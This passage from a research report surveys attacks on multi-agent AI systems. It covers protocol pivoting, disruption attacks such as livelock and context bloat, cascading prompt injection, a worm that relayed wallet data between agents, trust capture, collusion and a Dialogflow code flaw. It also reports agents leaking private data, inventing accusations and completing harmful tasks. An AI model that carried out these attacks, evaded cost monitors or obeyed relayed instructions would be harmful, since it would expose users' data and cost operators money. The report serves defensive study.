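| DINUM, the French government's digital directorate | The server for the national open-data platform fetched addresses supplied to it | Fixed the flaw |
| City of Tangerang, Indonesia | The same type of flaw | Fixed the flaw |

Version 1.5.0 of Google's toolbox contains the fix, according to Antipov (2026) in the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*. Mohiuddin also says that five MCP servers run by US federal bodies still have unresolved findings, including one that handles claims for Veterans Affairs.

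The evidence for the five fixes is uneven. Google has published its own account of the flaw. For JPMorgan and Weaviate, Stanciuc relies on Mohiuddin's October update, including for the medium-severity rating of JPMorgan's flaw.

### Is protocol pivoting a new kind of attack?

Mohiuddin presents these flaws as part of a larger problem called protocol pivoting, in which an attacker enters through one agent protocol and uses the trust between components to act through another. The Syed draft describes four steps, which might look like this in the travel example:

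1. The travel planner reads a web page that contains an injected instruction.
2. The instruction makes the planner call an MCP tool that reaches an internal service of the travel company.
3. The planner delegates a task to the hotel agent over A2A. The hotel agent trusts the task because it comes from the planner.
4. The hotel agent negotiates with an outside supplier in the planner's name.

Each agent performs a permitted action, and only the first handles the attacker's original text. Multi-hop identity loss makes the later steps easier because the hotel agent can confirm that the planner sent the task but not that the traveller wanted it. Checks designed for MCP alone or A2A alone could miss the connection between the steps.

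Movement between protocols is plausible, but the five flaws are not examples of it. Each is a fault in a single MCP server, and none of the fixes concerned a second protocol. At most, they show that the second step is possible in real software. The draft leaves movement between protocols as "an area for further analysis".

The flaws bear more directly on another claim, which Mohiuddin made in May. He argued that request forgery in MCP servers was a structural problem, and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would make the same mistake. He later wrote that the reports from Google, JPMorgan and a national government were "the moment the May argument stopped being a guess". Five unrelated cases rule out a single faulty library as the explanation. But Mohiuddin was looking for this flaw, and five cases don't show how common it is unless we know how many servers he examined.

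In a broader scan, BlueRock Security analyzed more than 7,000 MCP servers and found 36.7% vulnerable to request forgery, according to the security company CloudSEK. Other accounts of the same scan describe these servers as only potentially vulnerable. Even if all of them are vulnerable, that would not prove that MCP causes the problem, because request forgery was common in web software long before agents existed. A fair comparison would need the rate among ordinary programs that also fetch addresses for their users.

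The JPMorgan case suggests ordinary carelessness. One of the server's two tools checked each address against an approved list, but the other fetched any address it was given, so the developers knew the remedy and applied it to only one tool. They also introduced the flaw themselves, since the Amazon project from which JPMorgan adapted the component never fetched addresses supplied by the caller.

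Other security companies describe familiar mistakes. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* calls request forgery and the careless forwarding of tokens "old web vulnerabilities in new packaging". Akamai found flaws in three MCP servers for databases, including one with the maximum severity score of 10. The flaws involved unchecked input in database queries, missing logins and data open to anyone.

Agents change who can exploit such errors. In an ordinary web application, an attacker usually has to send the forged address to the server. An agent's model chooses the address after reading web pages, cards and other agents' replies, so anyone who can place text in front of the model may be able to control where the server sends requests. Google's entry lists both a malicious prompt and a direct attacker as possible causes. Strangers may therefore be able to exploit a server that only trusted employees can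 reach if one of those employees uses an agent.

The request-forgery flaws are best understood as an old weakness that agents have made easier to reach, and the standard fixes still work. Protocol pivoting resembles lateral movement, in which an intruder uses one computer's trusted connections to reach others. Its route through several agent protocols is new, and how much it matters will depend on whether someone carries out the whole chain against a working system.

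### Known flaws and known thefts

Most of the evidence on exfiltration concerns flaws that could allow theft, rather than known thefts. Google's entry for the flaw listed no reported attacks when it was published on 31 July 2026, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation the same day. Both statements may since have gone out of date, but on that evidence the severity score of 8.0 describes what an attacker could do. The theft of WhatsApp messages was a demonstration.

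Counts of flaws and exposed servers need the same caution. CloudSEK reports more than 30 newly catalogued flaws in MCP software in January and February 2026. It also cites a survey by Knostic, another security company, which found 1,862 MCP servers open to the internet and checked 119 by hand. All 119 disclosed their internal lists of tools without requiring a login. These servers did leak configuration data, but the people who collected it were researchers.

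In September 2025, researchers found a backdoor in postmark-mcp, a package that agents use to send email. The backdoor secretly copied outgoing messages to an address the attacker controlled. CloudSEK calls this the first confirmed case of a malicious MCP server in the wild. The attack needed no prompt injection or forged request, because users had given the package their email to send, and the protocol passes such data to servers in normal use.

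Attempts to hijack agents appear to be increasing. SmarterArticles cites figures from the security company Check Point, whose detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all prompts it observed. The figures don't measure how many attempts succeeded in stealing data, and better detection could account for some of the rise.

The small number of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that few have occurred. Stealing an agent's memory or copying its token doesn't disrupt the task it is doing, such as making a booking, and the records that might expose the theft are often divided among several companies. The postmark-mcp backdoor was discovered because the package's code was public, but a remote agent's code usually is not.

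## Disruption of joint work

Disruption damages the process by which agents reach an answer, whether or not the answer is correct. A traveller might receive a good itinerary for Paris three hours late, after the cheap fares have sold out, while the travel company pays eight times its usual bill for running its model. *OTora* (2026), a system for testing agents against such attacks, keeps the result correct while pushing the agent past its limits on time or cost. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) counts such an attack as successful even if the agent completes its task, because the wasted money is itself a harm.

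### Ways to hold up a booking

The hotel agent can accept a task and never reply, or reply so late that the price has changed. Neither looks suspicious at first, since honest agents also take time to book. The flight agent needs to know the hotel dates, so one silent agent can delay both bookings. The damage is greatest when the slow agent assigns the work. *From Thinker to Society* (2026), a survey of agent security, points out that delaying this agent leaves every agent that depends on it waiting.

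An agent can also waste time while appearing to work. In weakest-link delegation, the hotel agent passes the room request to whichever agent is least able to handle it, such as the weather agent, which then has to find another agent to take it. Each unnecessary handoff adds at least one model call.

In a livelock, the agents keep working but the job makes no progress. For example, the hotel agent might ask the payment agent to check the total and send the booking back, then ask it to check another detail, and so on indefinitely. The payment agent does each check honestly and has no reason to treat it as pointless.

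Context bloat means padding the shared task with unneeded text, such as forty pages of hotel rules. Every agent further down the chain has to read it. Model providers usually charge by the token (here, a short piece of text, not a credential), so each reading costs money.

The hotel agent can also appoint itself coordinator by editing the task to require that all work pass through it and that only it answer the traveller. The flight agent then sends its tickets to the hotel agent instead of to the travel planner, and the hotel agent decides when the job is finished.

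A hostile client, such as a sham travel service, can also flood the hotel agent with tasks or open connections. Fu and colleagues warn that this can shut out legitimate clients. Such an attack may not need much traffic. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of live agents with access to email, chat and files, a researcher stopped an agent owner's mail server with about ten emails, each carrying an attachment of roughly 10 MB.

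### Why padding gets more expensive

Padding costs more the longer a job lasts, because many agents send the whole history to the model each time they call it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, express this as a formula. If the opening prompt has P tokens and each reply adds T tokens, then over N calls the model reads:

N × P + (N(N − 1)/2) × T

If the hotel agent adds 1,000 useless tokens to every reply, the travel planner's model reads 190 × 1,000 = 190,000 extra tokens over 20 calls and 780,000 over 40. Doubling the length of the job roughly quadruples the waste.

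Zhang and colleagues checked that padding in a tool's reply is sent to the model again in later calls. They added 400 tokens to the first reply of a document-search tool and did not pad its later replies. The next three calls to the model each contained just over 400 extra tokens. When they padded every reply, the excess grew from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214.

Padding replies raises the bill modestly in short jobs. In four-turn sessions, the two attacks that padded replies from the start raised the effective cost by 19% to 31%. A stealthier version, which starts with small replies and pads later ones, did not raise it noticeably. An attacker therefore has good reason to combine padding with a method that prolongs the job.

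### What four attacks cost

In their AgentNet experiment, Laws and colleagues measured weakest-link delegation, livelock, context bloat and the self-appointed coordinator. They report no separate results for dropping or delaying tasks.

They give most results as multiples of a normal run, which the tables below convert into approximate amounts. With gpt-6.1-sol, for example, a normal run used 24,440 input tokens and 2.91 handovers between agents. Context bloat multiplied the input by 7.7, and livelock multiplied the handovers by 12.3:

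7.7 × 24,440 ≈ 188,000 tokens

12.3 × 2.91 ≈ 36 handovers

The figures for time, tokens and handovers cover only the runs that reached the malicious agent.

| gpt-6.1-sol | Reached | Accuracy | Time | Input tokens | Handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 91% | 45 s | 24,440 | 3 |
| Weakest-link delegation | 63% | 74% | 122 s | 90,000 | 19 |
| Livelock | 64% | 82% | 109 s | 86,000 | 36 |
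| Context bloat | 69% | 84% | 59 s | 188,000 | 4 |
| Self-appointed coordinator | 69% | 79% | 122 s | 142,000 | 36 |

| Qwen3.8-27B | Reached | Accuracy | Time | Input tokens | Handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 38% | 197 s | 20,928 | 2 |
| Weakest-link delegation | 42% | 43% | 453 s | 33,000 | 6 |
| Livelock | 51% | 28% | 414 s | 48,000 | 19 |
| Context bloat | 52% | 38% | 276 s | 31,000 | 3 |
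| Self-appointed coordinator | 52% | 37% | 631 s | 86,000 | 16 |

The attacks show up in different measurements. Context bloat used the most input tokens of any attack on gpt-6.1-sol, but it added only 14 seconds and about one handover, so a user would hardly notice it. Livelock used less than half as many input tokens but passed the task around the team 36 times. A monitor that counted only handovers would miss context bloat, and one that measured only running time might miss it too.

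Laws and colleagues used less padding in the context bloat attack on Qwen because they had configured it to read at most 32,768 tokens at once. Its small increase under this attack therefore does not show that it resisted the attack. An attacker can in principle add padding until it fills the model's context window.

Average token use across all runs is lower because some tasks never reached the attacker. If those runs used the normal number of input tokens, context bloat raised the gpt-6.1-sol team's average input to about 137,000 tokens, or 5.6 times normal.

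### Correct answers at a higher price

With gpt-6.1-sol, accuracy fell from 91% to between 74% and 84%. With 100 runs, the fall to 84% could be due to chance, but the fall to 74% probably is not. The team still answered most questions correctly, so an operator who checked only the answers would often miss the attack. A wrong answer would also be weak evidence of an attack, since the team got 9% wrong with no attacker.

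These figures somewhat understate the damage because accuracy appears to cover all 100 runs, including those that never reached the malicious agent. For instance, no whole number of correct answers out of 64 rounds to the 82% given for livelock. If the runs that never reached the malicious agent were correct 91% of the time, accuracy in the others was between about 64% and 81%. Most attacked runs still ended in a correct answer.

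The weaker Qwen team lost at most one percentage point of accuracy under three of the attacks, and under weakest-link delegation its accuracy rose from 38% to 43%. Laws and colleagues suggest that the additional handovers helped. The Qwen team normally answers after fewer than two handovers, often before every agent has contributed, and a detour gives more of them a chance to do so. They offer the same explanation for the self-appointed coordinator. For context bloat, they instead point out that the padding repeated the main task, and that earlier research found that repeating a prompt can improve a model's answer.

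These explanations are plausible, but a rise of five points in 100 runs could easily be due to chance. Extra handovers also cannot fully explain the rise, because livelock gave the Qwen team the most handovers of all and its accuracy fell to 28%.

### Overflowing a shared message board

Some agent teams communicate through a shared message board, which researchers call a blackboard, instead of passing a task from one agent to the next. *Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents a testing platform built around such boards. Agents post their plans and preferences, read each other's posts, and then take their final actions. A board can include the whole team or only some of its members, and nobody can delete a message.

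The platform has three tasks:

- **Meetings:** ten agents schedule 15 meetings to suit everyone's preferred times and travel between buildings.
- **Home energy:** eight agents, each running one home, schedule appliances so that the neighbourhood draws as little as possible from the main grid.
- **Outfits:** six agents choose clothes for a party, following rules about colours and about matching their friends.

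A program can calculate a joint score for each task, so the researchers can measure how far an attack reduces it. They ran all three tasks without an attacker on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano. The average scores on the meeting task were 83.1, 81.8 and 72.8 out of 100. Then, using GPT-4.1-mini, they ran attacks on the meeting task to test all three security goals.

| Goal | Attack | Result |
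|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | One agent asks another for a third party's private details | Details obtained with 100% accuracy |
| Integrity | A malicious team member posts misleading messages | Score fell from 81.8 to 81.7 |
| Integrity | An outsider poisons the messages once, twice or three times | Score fell to 80.8, 80.6 and 79.1 |
| Availability | An attacker overflows the agents' context | Succeeded in all 30 runs |

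In the confidentiality test, the agent had explicit instructions not to reveal anyone's private information, and another model judged whether the details were accurate. The integrity attacks barely worked. A loss of 0.1 points, when scores typically varied by about nine points between runs, does not support Nakamura and colleagues' claim that one malicious agent is enough to misalign the whole system. More poisoning appeared to do more damage, but even the largest loss was small.

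Context overflow exploits the limit on how much text each agent's model can read at once. The board's history takes up part of that space, and an attacker fills the rest with long posts until the next call to the model fails with an error. The researchers counted this error as a successful attack. The agent then cannot schedule its meetings at all, whereas context bloat in AgentNet left the agents working, but at greater expense.

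Nakamura and colleagues report that the attack needed "only a fraction of the cost" of completing the task, and that it gets cheaper as more agents join, but they do not give the fraction. The reason is fairly clear, since an attacker writes a post once and every agent on the board has to read it. The result depends on each agent reading the full history. A board that limited the length of posts, or showed agents only recent ones, would be harder to overflow.

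The same research group later used the platform to study collusion. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested nineteen models by giving pairs of agents a private channel. In eleven of the models, the pair gained some advantage over the rest of the team without anyone telling it to collude, but chance alone would produce a similar number.

A simulated hospital network gave a clearer result. When the researchers told a group of agents to reduce the team's overall result, the damage depended on what the group controlled. They measured damage as regret, the shortfall from the best possible result on a scale from 0 to 1, which was normally between 0.04 and 0.09. Regret was between 0.16 and 0.30 when the group included the agent supplying shared resources, and between 0.07 and 0.20 when it included only ordinary departments. This may help explain the weak integrity results in *Terrarium*,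 where the malicious agent controlled only its own meetings.

*Colosseum* does not repeat the overflow attack, so the 100% success rate still applies only to GPT-4.1-mini. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, have since increased agents' token use without causing an error. They built malicious MCP servers that drew agents into long series of calls and returned the genuine result only at the end. In the most extreme case, Mistral Large wrote an average of 57,255 tokens per question instead of 87, or 658 times as many. On one benchmark, Llama 3.3 70B both did the extra work and answered correctly on 96.2% of questions, compared with 98.1% correct with non-malicious servers.

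### Who pays

Each company normally pays for its own agent's model. If the hotel agent pads a booking with extra text, the flight and payment companies pay for their models to read it, while the hotel agent can copy the text in without using a model. Laws and colleagues describe shifting the cost onto honest agents as one of the attacker's aims.

The travel company could pass its share of the cost on to the traveller if it charges for each use. If it charges a flat monthly fee, the company pays, and a malicious customer can exploit this. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) studied business software sold by subscription, with an attacker who was both a customer and the supplier of an additional tool. In one test, an agent had to create a chat channel and post a message. The attacker's request also told it to confirm that the staff directory had finished updating, but new updates kept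 arriving, so the agent could never do so. In each of three trials, the agent made 200 tool calls instead of five and stopped only because it reached the limit. It had created the channel correctly, so a check of the task would have found nothing wrong.

Zhang and colleagues report the cost of similar waste. Their 69 attacked sessions cost $0.82 on average and $3.40 at most, while nine normal sessions averaged about $0.014. At those averages, 10,000 attacked sessions would cost $8,200 instead of $140. The comparison is rough because the normal sessions used a different task and the models were mostly older ones, such as GPT-4o.

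A company that runs models on its own machines may lose capacity instead. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, attacked jobs filled between 35% and 74% of the memory the server uses to keep track of the text it is processing, which leaves less for other customers. The traveller who misses a cheap fare also loses money, but that loss doesn't appear on a bill.

The client agent's operator cannot count on tool suppliers to limit these costs. Zhang and colleagues read the code of 95 randomly chosen public projects for MCP servers and connections, and found a working safeguard against runaway use in 17, only one of which limited spending.

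### Attack or bad design?

Honest agents can produce all of these symptoms. An orchestrator that forwards the entire conversation to every agent pads their input much as an attacker would, and two agents with overlapping duties may keep passing a booking back and forth. *Agents of Chaos* cites research that found circular exchanges in seven frameworks for agent teams.

The study also ran an experiment prompted by a false alarm. Two agents kept replying to each other, and their owner panicked and shut one down, but a user had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then created a real loop by telling each agent to respond whenever the other posted. It lasted at least nine days but used only about 60,000 tokens, less than a third of the input in one padded AgentNet run, so a loop's duration is a poor guide to its token use.

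A better starting point is the amount of resources that attack-free runs of the same task use. Chen and colleagues use such runs to set a budget for each part of a job, and they check progress in the application's own records instead of relying on an agent's report. For a hotel booking, the operator could check whether a reservation or payment has appeared. Thirty handovers may be reasonable if they complete a difficult group booking, but they suggest a problem if the records haven't changed. Setting the threshold requires knowing how much ordinary runs vary as well as their average. For example, the 14 seconds that context bloat added in AgentNet might be within the normal range.

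Neither check identifies the cause. The operator could rerun the booking with a different hotel agent and nothing else changed. If the waste continues, the workflow itself is probably at fault. If it stops, the original hotel agent was involved, but it may have had a bug rather than been part of an attack. Repeated waste that always falls on other companies, or that began just after the hotel agent changed, would be stronger evidence of an attack.

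Reading the messages may not reveal whether the disruption was deliberate. In Yu and colleagues' test, the tool truthfully reported that the directory was still updating, and asking an agent to confirm that an update has finished is a normal request. A careless employee could have written the same instruction and caused the same 200 calls.

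## How a compromise spreads from agent to agent

A hostile hotel agent can harm the flight agent without contacting it or knowing that it exists, because the travel planner forwards the hotel dates to the flight agent.

Harm can reach agents outside the attacker's own contacts by three routes:

| Route | What the next agent has to do | Travel example |
|---|---|---|
| False content reused in good faith | Believe it | Wrong hotel dates lead to wrong flights |
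| Instructions that make each receiver pass them on | Obey them, and have a way to contact others | The hotel agent's reply makes the planner send the same text to the flight agent |
| Control of a platform or memory that several agents share | Nothing beyond its normal work | The agents run on one cloud account, and the attacker has got into it |

### False content reused in good faith

Laws and colleagues showed that one false reply can spoil a team's answer. The damage also depends on where the falsehood enters. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated teams by corrupting one communication channel at a time. Each channel is one-way, so two agents that talk to each other are connected by two channels.

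The researchers first let a team of agents complete a task undisturbed. Then they repeated the task while a program replaced the messages on one channel with relevant but false information written by a language model. The agents further along were honest and could ignore the false information, correct it or build on it. An attack counted as successful if it changed the team's answer from right to wrong.

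They used eight layouts:

| Layout | Agents | Channels | Who talks to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 4 | Each agent passes its work to the next |
| Ring | 5 | 5 | A chain that closes into a circle |
| Hub | 5 | 8 | Every agent talks only to a central one |
| Hierarchy | 6 | 10 | Supervisors and subordinates |
| Hybrid | 6 | 14 | Supervisors and subordinates, with more links |
| Mesh | 5 | 20 | Every agent talks to every other |
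| Two random layouts | 7 | About 20 and 22 | Links placed by chance |

The teams did three kinds of work. In customer service, five agents decided on refunds, exchanges and repairs, and each saw only the records its role required. In software engineering, every agent had the full specification of the program. In debates, identical agents all received the same question. The teams ran on five models with downloadable weights, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

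In customer service, corrupting a channel spoiled an average of about 35% of otherwise correct answers in the chain and 10% in the mesh. In the debates, the average was at most about 7%. A supervisor at the end of a chain receives one version of the facts, while an agent in a mesh can compare several. But extra links help only if a second agent has the relevant fact. The travel planner is more like the customer-service team than the debates, because only the hotel agent has information on which rooms are free.

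A few channels accounted for most of the successful attacks. In customer service, the worst 20% accounted for 59%. This figure is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues picked the worst channels from the same results they then counted, and chance alone would make some channels look worse than others.

Better evidence comes from a score the researchers calculated without using attack results. It averages a channel's rank on eight measures. Six describe the layout, such as the share of the shortest paths between agents that run through the channel. The other two come from runs without an attacker and measure how far accuracy falls when the researchers remove the channel or blank out its messages. The top 20% of channels by this score accounted for 42.9% of successful attacks, compared with 22.0% for a random choice. With the six layout measures alone, the share was only 24.9%, so knowing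 which agents talk to each other does little to show which messages a team depends on.

The most damaging channels carried messages from internal agents, such as the supervisor and the agent that handles transactions. In the ring, corrupting these channels succeeded about 70% of the time, compared with between 5% and 18% for the customer-facing and database agents. Of these two, the database agent was more dangerous because other agents accepted its reports as fact but were more sceptical of customers' statements.

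An outsider cannot easily reach the most dangerous channels. To corrupt the supervisor's messages, an attacker must take over an internal agent or intercept its traffic, whereas anyone who can edit a customer record can influence the database agent. When the researchers limited attacks to channels an outsider could realistically reach, the success rate was 16.3% in the hub and 4% to 5% in the chain, ring, mesh and hybrid. The higher figures therefore apply to an attacker who already has inside access.

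Li and colleagues also used a detector that compares each message with the receiver's other evidence. It prevented 32.2% of attacks when it checked only the top-scoring 20% of channels, and 34.0% when it checked every channel. Choosing the right channels therefore saves a lot of checking, but about two-thirds of attacks got past this detector even when it checked every channel.

### Cascading injection

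A false date spreads only if other agents happen to use it, but in a cascading injection, a compromised agent exploits the trust between agents to spread malicious instructions through the system. The hotel agent's reply might tell the travel planner to copy the attacker's command into its request to the flight agent, which then receives the command from a client it trusts. If the instructions first arrived through an MCP tool, the attack would also be protocol pivoting.

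In *ACIARENA*, An, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 28 such attacks and 1,356 test cases and ran it on six widely used systems for agent teams, with one malicious agent at a time. The malicious text could enter through an agent's input, the profile that defines its role, or a message in transit. The attacks aimed to hijack the system (make it do something the user did not ask for), disrupt its work, or exfiltrate data.

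To write the attacks, a program repeatedly reworded them, tried them on the systems and kept the versions that looked most like normal text and did the most harm. The results therefore reflect a persistent attacker. These are the success rates on programming tasks with the model GPT-4o-mini:

| System | Tasks solved without an attack | Hijacking | Disruption | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
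| MetaGPT | 51% | 100% | 89% | 80% |
| LLM Debate | 54% | 100% | 87% | 80% |
| Self Consistency | 53% | 95% | 77% | 80% |
| AutoGen | 51% | 81% | 91% | 78% |
| AgentVerse | 58% | 48% | 46% | 80% |
| CAMEL | 14% | 20% | 59% | 26% |

CAMEL looks the safest, but it solved only 14% of the tasks even when there was no attacker. An and colleagues conclude that it often failed to carry out the injected instructions, just as it failed to carry out the user's. Programming was the most vulnerable kind of work, because a harmful line is easy to hide in a program and takes effect when someone runs the code. In mathematics, science and medicine, hijacking succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time, depending on the system.

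A team's layout explains only part of its vulnerability. An and colleagues tested the CORBA attack, which spreads instructions that block agents from working, on teams with the same layout but different roles. It succeeded almost every time with some sets of roles and hardly ever with others. Systems with a critic, an agent that reviews the others' work, were generally more secure. But in CAMEL running on GPT-4o, the critic was the most dangerous agent for an attacker to control when the goal was hijacking.

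The success rates come from the system's final response, so 100% doesn't mean that every agent obeyed or repeated the instructions. To measure spread, An and colleagues give more weight to attacks that begin further from the final response. If L is the number of steps between a malicious agent and the final response, and S is that agent's success rate, their propagation index is:

Σ(L × S) / ΣL

Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time from one step away and 50% from three steps away. The simple average is 70%, but the index is (1 × 90 + 3 × 50) / 4 = 60%. By this measure, MetaGPT's structured exchanges limited the spread of malicious text, despite high overall attack success rates. All of these results come from simulations with models that are now old.

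### A worm on a live platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes test attacks on a live, sandboxed internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, had built up weeks of conversation history. The agents ran on models from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 class. They could post and vote on a forum, send private messages, trade goods and pay one another. A timer activated each agent every few minutes, so the agents acted without waiting for their owners.

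The researchers found four risks at the level of the network, which they call propagation, amplification, trust capture and invisibility.

To test propagation, researchers sent one agent a message presented as a relay game. It asked the agent to fetch its owner's private wallet data, send the data back, and forward the instructions to another agent from the directory. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The victims' owners paid for the more than 100 model calls this used.

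This worm needed agents that could look up strangers, message them and read private data. A hotel agent that can only reply to the travel planner could not choose a new victim, but the planner could. Each agent forwarded the message to only one other. If each had forwarded it to two, the number of new victims could have doubled at every step.

In amplification, other agents make a false claim more convincing. The researchers manipulated one agent into posting a warning that another was behaving suspiciously, and nudged a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it. Some agents invented evidence, such as a claim that the accused agent had been "probing for access permissions". An agent that called the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes. Nothing in the thread pointed to the attacker.

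In trust capture, the attacker takes control of how agents check claims. Three accounts run by the attacker, all with official-sounding names, contacted agents about an invented audit, and each said the other two could confirm it. An agent that checked before answering was therefore asking the attacker again. Many agents complied. One named five agents it had messaged privately and summarised each conversation, and another added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions.

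An attacker can stay hidden by using an unwitting agent as a go-between. The researchers told one agent that it was the "onboarding buddy" of a second agent and should ask about its set-up. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire instead of forwarding theirs. To the second agent, this looked like a helpful request from a peer. Over five messages it disclosed its owner's medical schedule, preferred pharmacy, disability accommodation and emergency contact, which the first agent passed on.

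Microsoft Research does not give success rates for these attacks, so the case studies show what can happen on a platform where agents talk freely to strangers, but not how often it would happen.

### Warnings spread too

Some agents on Microsoft's platform resisted. One dismissed the false auditors, saying "a chorus is not a credential". Another began posting regular warnings about suspicious content, although its instructions contained only a general rule to protect its owner's data. A third wrote a manifesto on privacy that became one of the forum's top posts, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before.

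Microsoft Research sees this as a norm spreading through the network. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how much the manifesto contributed. The forum is an unreliable defence, because posts and votes had spread the false accusation before they spread the warnings.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is a study of ideas and goals that spread between agents by open persuasion. The researchers put an idea in one agent's standing instructions, and that agent persuaded others through ordinary messages. Agents also wrote the idea into files, where it survived after they had lost their earlier context. An agent can therefore pass on an attacker's goal without any hidden command. The idea did not spread to agents that had explicit warnings about self-propagating ideas, which is some evidence that warning agents in advance may help.

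### One edit permission in Google's platform

An attacker who controls something that several agents share doesn't have to deceive any of them. *Rogue Agent*, published by the security company Varonis in July 2026, describes a flaw that made this possible in Dialogflow CX, a Google Cloud service that companies use to build customer-service chatbots. Permission to edit one agent could expose others in the same project, the unit in which Google Cloud groups a customer's resources.

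Dialogflow lets developers add pieces of Python code, called Code Blocks, to an agent's conversations. Google ran the Code Blocks of every agent in a project in one shared environment, which customers could not inspect. The attack worked as follows:

1. The attacker obtained permission to edit one agent, for example by taking over a developer's account.
2. The attacker added a Code Block that replaced the file responsible for running all Code Blocks in the environment.
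3. From then on, any agent in the project that used Code Blocks ran the attacker's version. It could copy whole conversations and make the agent display chosen text, such as a false request to log in again.
4. The attacker restored the original Code Block. The replaced file stayed in the shared environment, and the customer's logs did not record the change.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that a permission that appeared to let users edit content actually let them run code, and that the attack did not touch the model. The attacker needed access to an agent in each project, and agents without Code Blocks did not use the shared environment, so the flaw did not expose every Dialogflow customer at once.

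Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google issued a first security update in April 2026 and finished the repair in June. Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), based on findings that Varonis shared before publication, also describes the flaw as patched. The researchers attacked the real service, but only in their own project. Varonis knows of no criminal use before the repair, but the attack left so little in the logs that such use could have gone unnoticed.

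Unit 42 found a related weakness in Vertex AI, another Google platform. Its researchers took over one service agent. In Google Cloud, this term means an account that a Google service uses to act for a customer, not an AI agent. Broad default permissions then gave the researchers access to data across the customer's project and to restricted source code in one of Google's own projects. Google revised its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses these accounts.

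A compromise can also spread through shared memory, where it can outlast the agent that introduced it. If the hotel agent writes a false cancellation policy into a memory that every agent reads, disconnecting the hotel agent doesn't remove the policy. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 197 works on the security of agent teams and found far less research on recovery than on spread. Stored memories, delegated permissions and new agents started by the compromised one may all remain after it is removed.

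### Does securing each agent secure the network?

If every agent resists attack when tested alone, a network of them might seem safe too. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, tested this idea by giving the same harmful requests to single agents and to teams in simulated environments. The table shows the share of harmful tasks that agents running on GPT-4o completed:

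| Arrangement | Web browsing (100 tasks) | Programming (160 tasks) | Desktop use (44 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator with four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The worst arrangement for browsing was an orchestrator with two specialists, which completed 38% of the harmful tasks, 3.8 times as many as a single agent. It refused 40% of requests at the planning stage, while the single agent refused 75%. It handled ordinary tasks at least as well as the single agent, so a test of its usefulness would not have revealed the problem. Hagag and colleagues suggest that dividing the work hides its purpose, since a specialist told only to click a button cannot see that the click completes a fraud.

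Other results support the idea that secure agents make a secure network. An orchestrator with one executor completed only 5% of the harmful browsing tasks, half the single agent's rate. Better-aligned models also completed few of these tasks in teams, with GPT-5.4 never exceeding 3% in any arrangement and Claude Sonnet 4 never exceeding 7%. On desktop tasks, however, even strong models became more vulnerable with simple delegation. The attacker in these tests was also a malicious user, and a compromised agent might do more damage from inside the team.

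Yang and colleagues warn that a failure in a team doesn't prove that teamwork caused it. Proving that requires a comparison in which the agents no longer interact. Hagag and colleagues make such a comparison by testing a single agent, but An and colleagues compare teams mainly with other teams. Some of their high success rates may therefore come from a model that would have obeyed the same instruction by itself.

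Protecting each agent can also reduce one risk while increasing another. An and colleagues tested a common defence that repeats the user's task after any outside text. In MetaGPT, it cut hijacking from 79% to 10% but raised exfiltration from 60% to 72%. The exfiltration attacks were disguised as part of the legitimate task, so repeating the task reinforced them.

Securing a single agent could have stopped Microsoft's worm. Each agent forwarded the message to only one other, so the worm would have stopped at the first agent that refused to obey it. *From Thinker to Society* argues that fixing single agents cannot resolve collective risks, including the viral spread of harmful instructions, but that claim is too strong for this case. False content is harder to stop this way, because a well-secured flight agent will still book the wrong week if the dates it receives are plausible. In Dialogflow,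 the attacker replaced code that ran beneath the agents, so a better model or stricter instructions would not have protected any of them, and only isolation between the agents could have contained the damage.

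## Defences that prevent or contain an attack

Suppose an attacker breaks into a hotel company that the travel planner has used for two years. The hotel agent keeps its name, address, Agent Card and signing key, so checking the card does not reveal the break-in. A traveller asks for a room in Paris for under €200 a night. The attacker wants to pass off a €240 room as one costing €180, collect the traveller's passport number, keep a working copy of the payment token, and run up the planner's costs by repeatedly pausing the booking.

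### Authentication and signatures

Authentication at every hop keeps out an impostor who lacks the hotel company's keys, but here the attacker is using the company's own agent, which logs in as usual. The main drawback is the administrative work. According to AGNTCY, a company that wants to call a partner's agent normally has to register with the partner's login server, exchange a secret and manage it, once for every agent and every partner.

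Message signing protects a message wherever it travels, in the same way that a signature protects an Agent Card. Checking the signature on an offer would expose an intermediary that changed the price along the way. It does not expose the compromised hotel agent:

1. The hotel agent writes an offer of €180.
2. Its software signs the offer with the company's genuine key.
3. The planner checks the signature against the company's public key, and the check succeeds.

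The signature proves that the hotel agent sent a price of €180, but the hotel will still charge €240. Signature checks start to fail only after the company discovers the break-in and revokes the key, and only for clients that look up revoked keys.

### Permissions, credentials and data

Fu and colleagues recommend that every agent check permissions itself. A hotel agent then cannot use a traveller's hotel token to buy a flight. However, each agent has to maintain its own rules, and these cannot stop a harmful request that falls within the permission, such as a booking for an overpriced room.

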